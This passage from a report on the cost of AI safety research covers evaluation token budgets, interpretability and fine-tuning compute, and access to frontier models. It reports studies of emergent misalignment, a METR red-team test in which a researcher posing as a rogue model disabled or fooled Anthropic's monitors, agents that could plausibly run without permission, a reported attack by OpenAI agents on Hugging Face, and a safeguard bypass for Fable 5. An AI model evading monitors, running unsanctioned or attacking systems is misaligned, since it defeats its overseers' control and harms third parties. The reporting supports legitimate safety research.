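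The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR (2026) measured slower rates over longer periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Growth in tokens per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.5- to 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, measured in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 3.9- to 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 5- to 10-fold |

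This calculation is most likely to be wrong if newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. AISI's law relates the tokens a task needs to its length, and that relationship could hold even as the tokens needed at every length fell. McFadyen and colleagues found some evidence of this. Newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, with the largest reductions on the hacking challenges and the medical questions, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. If the tokens needed for a given task halved every year, the number needed at the frontier would grow 2.5-fold to 5-fold a year instead. That growth would stop only if the tokens needed for a given task fell by a factor of five to ten every year.

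The calculation is also uncertain because AISI has tested the law in only two fields, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The law describes the cheapest success on each task, but a tester also pays for failures, and a failing agent may use its entire token budget. That would make the bill larger than the calculation implies. On the other hand, horizons may not keep doubling so fast, which would make it smaller.

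Token prices do little to offset the rising cost of evaluations, because companies have charged roughly the same per token for each new generation of their models. If testing this year's best model on tasks at the limit of its ability takes $10,000 of tokens, the equivalent test of next year's best model would cost $50,000 to $100,000. Repeating this year's test next year with whichever model is cheapest by then would cost about $770, if prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate.

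Cottier, who described this divergence in 2025, guessed that thorough, timely evaluations might cost millions of dollars a year. Some funders have started to pay for computing separately. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch's "compute budget", the only grant on the list with that label. It would pay for about 63 PaperBench evaluations at the older prices, or for fewer than two versions of the leaderboard with eight attempts at everything. The same funder gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support in October, some of which may also go on computing. But Epoch's own tests have become very long. In its MirrorCode benchmark, an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch, and AISI mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 600 attempts of that size would use up the $600,000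 grant. Not every evaluator has to pay this much, since AI companies have given METR tokens for its work.

### Whether agents cost more per hour of work

A time horizon measures what a model can do when the tester spends freely, so part of the rise in horizons might come from higher spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed checking this by calculating an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the hours the task takes a person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon that uses $20 worth of tokens on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

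Ord couldn't use METR's total spending for this, because METR often lets a model continue long after it has stopped improving. He instead used a METR chart showing the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. He marked the point on each model's curve where the hourly cost is lowest, and a later point where spending has to rise by 10% to lengthen the horizon by 1%.

At each model's cheapest point, the hourly cost was $0.40 for Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of each model's ability, the hourly cost was $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He cautioned that the chart covered few models and that the costs for the OpenAI models appeared to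 be estimates based on an older model, o1.

METR's records of individual attempts support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, far less than Ord's method implies. The method overstates the cost because METR fits a model's horizon to its results on tasks of every length. Success on a four-hour task raises the estimated horizon, so a model reaches its full horizon only with a spending limit high enough for four-hour tasks. Ord's method then divides that limit by a horizon of less than two hours.

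Since 2024, horizons have also grown as fast with a limit on cost as without one. They have doubled about every three months even when an attempt counts as a success only if it costs less than a quarter of what a person would charge for the task, and the same is true with a limit of one thirty-second. This evidence has weaknesses too, because it relies on list prices and a guess about the split between input and output tokens, and because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. But it uses the costs of actual attempts, so it is the better guide to whether an hour of an agent's work is getting more expensive.

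Evaluations may not stay affordable. If the cost per hour of work stays the same, a task ten times as long costs ten times as much, which matches the upper end of the token calculation. A business can also stop an agent when it is no longer worth the cost, but an evaluator trying to find the limit of the agent's ability has to keep paying for it to run.

### Staff time and human comparisons

The cost of a time-horizon evaluation includes staff time as well as tokens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and fix any faults it causes. They then start six runs of every task, about a thousand in all. The runs could finish within a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

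In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said the limit per run was about 8 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a thousand runs would cost at most $8,000. Three people who each earn $10,000 a month would cost $15,000 for two weeks, which is more than the tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, the tokens could cost up to $50,000.

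METR also has to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Rein thought that human attempts at METR's main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost even more.

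The cost of having people attempt the tasks rises in proportion to the tasks' length. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, and some of the attempts would fail. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month's work.

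METR may soon need tasks that take 160 hours. By November 2026, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on its newest tasks. If those horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach 160 hours in about nine months.

In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. The shortage of long tasks made the results very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker said in an interview with Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

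How much a funder should pay for more accurate measurements of how long tasks take people depends on how the measurements will be used. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Rough times are therefore good enough for following the trend, but a company that promises extra safeguards once a model can do a week's work needs more accurate ones.

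### Ways to spend less

Different groups often pay for the same evaluation. An AI company runs a benchmark, a university repeats part of it, and an auditor runs it again, and each may publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition wants evaluators to publish full logs in a common format, so that the next group can study them without rerunning the agents. According to Hugging Face's article, using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. That is hard to reconcile with the article's own figures, because using a result twice halves the cost, while Ndzomga's filter cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shared logs do have the advantage of keeping the full results, including those for the hardest tasks. But somebody still has to pay for the first test of each new model, and METR keeps some of its tasks private.

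Smaller sets of tasks work best for routine comparisons, such as checking whether a small update has made an agent worse. A tester can save the full set for major releases.

Evaluators could save much more money by forecasting results from cheap runs. They might test a model with 1 million, 3 million and 10 million tokens per task, then extend the curve to predict its score with 100 million. AISI is developing such methods but still lists the problem as an open question. The average score over many tasks is easier to predict than the result of a single long task, because the average tends to rise smoothly with the token budget. For example, a forecast from runs below 30 million tokens could easily have missed that a model would finish The Last Ones.

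*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) proposes a method for deciding during a run whether to continue it. The method uses a model's scores on other tests and its progress so far to predict how much the model would gain from more computing, and stops the run when the gain isn't worth the price. This could prevent a lot of waste. On the medical benchmark in AISI's study, for example, every model had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, although the limit was 10 million. But the method could also stop a model that was about to succeed, which is most likely with a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

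## What interpretability and training experiments cost

Published interpretability and training studies have used from a few GPU-hours to tens of thousands. Where a study doesn't report its cost, the dollar figures below assume $3 per GPU-hour, about what specialist providers charged for an H100 in September 2026. Several studies used Nvidia's older A100 and A40 chips, which usually rent for less, so their costs were probably lower than these estimates.

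### Fine-tuning studies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on new examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that never mentions them. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model that often praises cats may start to praise cats too. They found the effect in OpenAI's models and in Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

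Most follow-up studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This saves so much memory that one chip is often enough. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a run took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or similar chip, which comes to between $1 and $3.75.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used 200 such runs to fine-tune eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and, as controls, on harmless counterparts to 12 of them. If each run took as long as the runs above, the study used 67 to 250 GPU-hours and cost $200 to $750, plus the cost of generating and grading answers. It used one random seed per run. Two more seeds would show how much the results depend on chance and would add at most $1,500.

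Some papers give totals for a whole project. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared ways of training a classifier to spot unsafe prompts, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a small Google model plans ahead. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an unusually complete total, though it isn't safety research.

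| Study | Model size | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Small enough for one consumer chip | 109 | $88.60 (actual bill) |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | 2 billion parameters | 250 | Up to $750 |
| *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | Small enough for one A100 or A40 | About 1,000 | Up to $3,000 |
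| *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* | Mostly 1 to 3 billion parameters | About 2,500 | $7,500 |

These totals don't all cover the same kinds of work. In the classifier study, the main experiment's training runs took only 45 of the 109 hours, and pilots, follow-ups, setup and other work took the rest. A single run in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* lasted two to six hours and cost at most $18, but the project's 2,500 hours also include tuning and configurations that the paper doesn't report. The 1,000 hours for the emergent-misalignment defences exclude preliminary experiments. If those hours were the same share of the project's total as the main training runs were in the classifier study, the whole project would have cost up to about $7,250.

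### Decomposing a large model into features

Interpretability can cost far more when researchers try to break down everything a model represents. At each layer, the model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. Many researchers believe that models represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. To separate the concepts, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, or features. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

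x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises a poor approximation and the use of too many features, so nearly every f is zero for a given piece of text. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

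Each stage of dictionary learning costs more for a larger model. Researchers first run the model on billions of tokens to collect activations, then train a dictionary of features on those activations. The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. For a full picture, researchers have to do this at every layer.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a single middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. A dictionary 32 times as large therefore gave only about 11 times as many working features. The team thought it had probably found only a tiny fraction of the features, and that finding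 all of them in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had taken.

That remark was an informal judgment about the methods of 2024, and nobody has attempted the project it describes. People still often quote it as evidence that interpretability needs enormous amounts of compute. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) also studied a single layer of GPT-4 and used a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training the model.

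Google DeepMind came closer to a complete decomposition, though on much smaller models. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for every layer of models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. This took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that would take an H100 about 43,000 hours at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, or about $130,000 at $3 an hour. The true figure could easily be double, because Google used high-precision arithmetic, which is slower. The team also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes).

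Training a single dictionary took fairly little compute. Google's eight-chip machines processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 features, so 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. The total compute was high because the team released more than 2,000 dictionaries, covering three places in each layer and several settings for how many features could be active at once. Lieberum and colleagues argued that researchers need a complete set like this to trace a computation through the whole model.

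Most users need much less computing. The planning study in the table used 26 of Google's dictionaries, one per layer, and its 250 GPU-hours went to its own experiments. If 100 projects used the collection, Google's computing would cost about $1,300 per project. Companies have kept releasing such collections, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries from the original Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope.

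Theorists can study the method for almost nothing. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains mathematically when the method fails and tests this account on toy models that each train in half an hour on one consumer chip. Its dictionary for a real language model took 24 hours on one A100 and cost at most $72. Some theory needs no chips. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, for example, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tries to work out what researchers should mean by a "circuit" in a neural network.

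It is hard to say how much understanding the larger sums bought. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a dictionary's approximation made a model much worse at predicting text, typically no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure a dictionary's quality, which makes claims of cheaper training hard to assess. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained a new kind of dictionary on 50 million tokens, one eightieth of what Google used for its smallest dictionaries, but this saves money only if the features are as useful.

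### The return to single neurons

Researchers could avoid the cost of dictionaries if they could understand a model's neurons, the individual units within its layers. They had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression came mostly from misreading the evidence, and that researchers can study networks directly.

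*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that explanations built from neurons could be as compact as those built from dictionary features.

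For safety work, neurons seem to be a reasonable substitute for trained tools, though they don't always perform as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering open-weight models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

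This approach replaces the cost of training dictionaries with the cost of describing neurons. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a public library of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. If an AI agent could describe a neuron for one cent, describing all of them would cost $86,000. If the price of AI at a fixed level of capability keeps falling about 13-fold a year, it would cost about $6,600 a year later. Chip rents have not fallen as steadily, so interpretability may get cheaper as more of the work moves from training to description.

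Larger models will still take more effort to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models needed on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed 286,000 neurons rather than about 14,000, which makes about 20 times as many to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that no one outside the AI companies knows whether the findings hold for the companies' private models.

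The teams that paid for the largest dictionaries have since changed their goals. Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the past year, partly to investigate actual misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models don't write down, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete list of features may well be as expensive as Anthropic said in 2024, but fewer people now think safety depends on having one.

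### Training models from scratch

Fine-tuning is a poor way to study how a model's original training shaped it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text to test whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect persisted after later training.

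As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training one such model on 500 billion tokens, for example, would take about 14,400 H100-hours and cost $43,000. Comparing four mixtures would cost about $170,000, not counting failed runs. A team could use a smaller model, but then a negative result might only mean that the model was too small to show the effect.

Fine-tuning experiments on the same subject don't settle the question. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs made from the same documents did. Fine-tuning uses a small amount of text after a model has already learned most of what it knows, so it is hard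 to infer from these results what the documents would do during the original training.

Donations can hide the cost of this kind of research. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied whether removing dangerous material from training data makes open-weight models safer. It used chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave for part of the work and a British public computing cluster for another part.

### When small models are enough

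Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether researchers can rely on small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-weight models showed it with both random seeds. Those two had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, while the smallest models showed almost no effect. A team that tested only an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that there was no effect.

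Trends among small models can also mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones seemed slightly less prone to the problem, although the result was not statistically significant. When they included models above 200 billion parameters, the larger ones were more prone to it. But their correlation depends on a handful of very large models, so the size at which the effect begins is uncertain.

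Training data can matter as much as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on their main test. This is partly expected because the test asks about safety and harm, which are close to what the medical data taught. Still, a researcher with one chip can study how misalignment spreads by choosing data that produces it in small models, and then check the main conclusions on a large one.

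That check is affordable, at least for fine-tuning. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least 17 H100s just to hold it. Renting 24 would cost $72 an hour. If each run took two hours, 100 runs would cost $14,400, compared with at most $375 for 100 of the small runs described earlier. The team would also need someone who can keep 24 chips working together, and finding that person may be harder than finding the money.

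Findings from large models can also hold in smaller ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found features that correspond to misaligned characters and control emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

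Using a cheaper training method can affect a study's results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from the use of LoRA, the technique that makes these studies cheap. Checking this means training all of a model's parameters, which usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 GPU. The original study relied partly on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method the service uses.

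Studying old models can mislead researchers as much as studying small ones. According to Cammarata, the belief that neurons are too tangled to understand came largely from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were understandable, but nearly all of them were after later improvements in network design, with no change in size or training data. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building expensive tools partly because of the quirks of one old network.

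### Does safety research increasingly need expensive computing?

The computing for most of the studies here, including several from the second half of 2026, cost less than one month of a researcher's pay. Suppose a fine-tuning project takes one person three months at $10,000 a month and uses $3,000 of computing. If chip rents doubled, the project would cost only 9% more. With the same staff costs, the comparison of four models trained from scratch, which used $170,000 of computing, would cost 85% more. A donor who mainly funds fine-tuning studies therefore has much less reason to worry about chip prices than one who funds pretraining research.

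The case that needs are rising is strongest for research on pretraining and on effects that appear only in very large models. In interpretability, the evidence suggests that needs are falling, because free dictionaries and work on neurons let researchers study models that few outsiders could have afforded to decompose in 2024. Google's interpretability bill was the largest, partly because the company had the chips and chose to cover every layer, which saved everyone else money.

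However, published studies are a biased sample, because they cover only what researchers could do with the computing they had, and many leave out failed runs. A team that needed $200,000 of computing and couldn't raise it would have dropped the idea or chosen a cheaper question, and neither decision would appear in a paper. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of training full sets of dictionaries had limited research outside industry, which suggests that some worthwhile projects never began. So the low cost of most published work is good evidence that useful research can be cheap, but weak evidence that more computing wouldn't help.

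## Access to frontier models that money alone does not buy

A team that can afford all the computing it wants may still be unable to study the model it cares about, because the company that made the model decides who can use it and how. Companies sell some kinds of access to anyone who pays, but give other kinds only to evaluators they have chosen, under rules about secrecy and publication.

### Levels of access

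| Kind of access | What researchers can do with it | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid public use | Test how released models behave | Buy it |
| Free credits | Run the same tests on a larger scale | Receive a gift or award from the company |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Measure dangerous abilities that the public version refuses to use | Agreement with the company |
| Fine-tuning | Train new behaviour into a model and study the effects | Buy it, for some models |
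| The model's full reasoning | Look for deception that the final answer doesn't reveal | Agreement with the company, or an open-weight model |
| The model's internals | Interpretability | Open-weight models, and rarely an agreement |
| Unreleased models | Find dangers before the model is in wide use | Agreement with the company |

Removing safeguards matters most for tests of hacking and biology. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that many users found the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model too broad. A researcher who pays for such a model and asks it to attack a practice network may learn more about the safeguards than about the model's ability. For this reason, AISI had the safeguards off when it tested how far Anthropic's models would go in a hacking exercise, according to Barchart's *Anthropic's IPO*.

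The argument for testing models before release is that a company's own staff may use them long before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company in those months. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

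Free access to a company's models still brings security costs for the recipient. METR (2026) classes keys to public models as ordinary data, and keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models without safeguards as more sensitive. METR explained in February 2026 that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they use a codename for it. After two security incidents in the spring, METR hired a security lead, made plans for a full-time security engineer and bought more help from an outside firm. Anthropic has also set new security requirements for outside groups that test its models' hacking abilities, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

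These costs are hard on small groups because they stay about the same no matter how much research a group does. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is 1% of a $20 million budget but 20% of a $1 million one.

### Donated credits

METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. A theft gives some idea of the amounts. In March 2026 attackers found a web application that a METR researcher had accidentally left open to the internet, and asked the agent running on it for its access key. Over three weeks they used tokens worth about $600,000, as much as Epoch AI received in its July grant for computing. METR was slow to notice, partly because its staff were accustomed to heavy use and strange error messages. The key had no spending limit, and because the tokens were free, there was no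 bill to alert them.

At the rate the thieves used tokens, a year's worth would cost about $10 million, though METR's use may be much higher or lower. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore probably pay for much of its use of public models if it had to, but most safety groups could not pay for theirs.

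The gifts to MATS, the training programme, are smaller and have published values. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $35,000 of credits from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google's academic programme in November 2025, and $120,000 of OpenAI services in March 2026. It also lists research grants from the AI company Thinking Machines but gives no value for them. The amounts rise, but three gifts from three companies are too few to show a trend.

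The gifts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI save MATS money but don't give its researchers a new kind of access. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent, Codex, both of which anyone can buy. Researchers can use Codex to write the software for an experiment, but they can't spend the gift on testing Claude. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, roughly 200 times the value of Google's award, so it could replace any of these gifts from its own funds. The gifts may also be worth less to MATS than their listed values, since it might not have bought $120,000 of OpenAI services with its own money.

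For a group that runs large evaluations, free tokens can make research look cheaper than it is. Suppose a nonprofit spends $4 million in cash, uses $1 million worth of donated tokens and publishes ten studies. It spends $400,000 in cash per study, but the full cost is $500,000. A donor funding the same work at a group without free tokens would have to pay the full cost. If the donations of tokens stopped, the nonprofit would have to raise 25% more cash or do less research.

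The nonprofit's dependence on the company could also grow quickly. The number of tokens needed to test new models at the limit of their ability may be growing at least fivefold a year. If the nonprofit kept up with that growth at constant prices, it would need $5 million of tokens the following year, more than the rest of its budget. The company could decline to give that much without reducing what it already gives.

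The companies that give tokens are often the ones the evaluators assess. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies to protect its independence, but would find it much harder to do without the companies' tokens and access. OpenAI compensates some outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, according to Stan Ventures, and says that payment never depends on the findings. Even so, a nonprofit that expects to need tokens again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides them.

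### Evaluators inside the companies

Some questions require more than access to a model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent has to examine the company's monitoring software and records. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test inside Anthropic. A METR researcher played the part of a rogue model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes a model would write while planning.

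That test contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and some confidential information. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. Part of the evidence came from details of the models' design that METR could not have obtained through paid use. These details showed that none of the models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

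In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and internal use. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

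METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions. The report is still useful to readers who trust METR's judgment, but other researchers can't check the missing evidence or build on it.

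OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on November 16. One of METR's tasks concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
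| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will see the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI must approve the staff and any requests for more access, and it can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

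Under an additional restriction, Apollo can publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In its general principles for assessors, which Constantin (2026) described in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication.

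Several researchers objected that OpenAI had promised more than this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet and that the company expects to deepen them. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

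Even free access of this kind takes a lot of staff time. Six people working for four months would cost $240,000 at the rate of $10,000 per person per month used in earlier examples. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, so its donors will cover the salaries while OpenAI covers the computing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. Since a place inside a company can't be bought, an extra grant to pay for staff at a group that already has one can be unusually valuable.

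Groups without such a place are worse off. Six organisations have agreements with at least one of the two companies, and METR has agreements with both. A new group would need a good record and strong security to be considered, but it is hard to build a record of testing unreleased models without access to any. The donor's $100,000 would not buy the group access. It can still use whatever the chosen evaluators publish, which is another reason the redactions matter.

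### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers can also lose access they were paying for. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

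Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put the models under export controls in a letter to Anthropic. An American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Barchart.

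Studies of either model had to stop for those 18 days, whatever their budget. A pilot as short as Transluce's would have lost nearly half its time. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a team that used Fable 5 only to write code could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but a team measuring Fable 5's behaviour had no replacement. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American researchers might have kept their access while foreign ones lost it. AISI, a British government body, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

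This is only one case, and it lasted less than three weeks, but it gives teams a reason to avoid building a long project around one company's newest model, especially if some team members are not American.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model gets most of the access listed in the first table at once. They can inspect the model's reasoning and internals, fine-tune it, or train away its refusals, and no company can cut off access halfway through a study.

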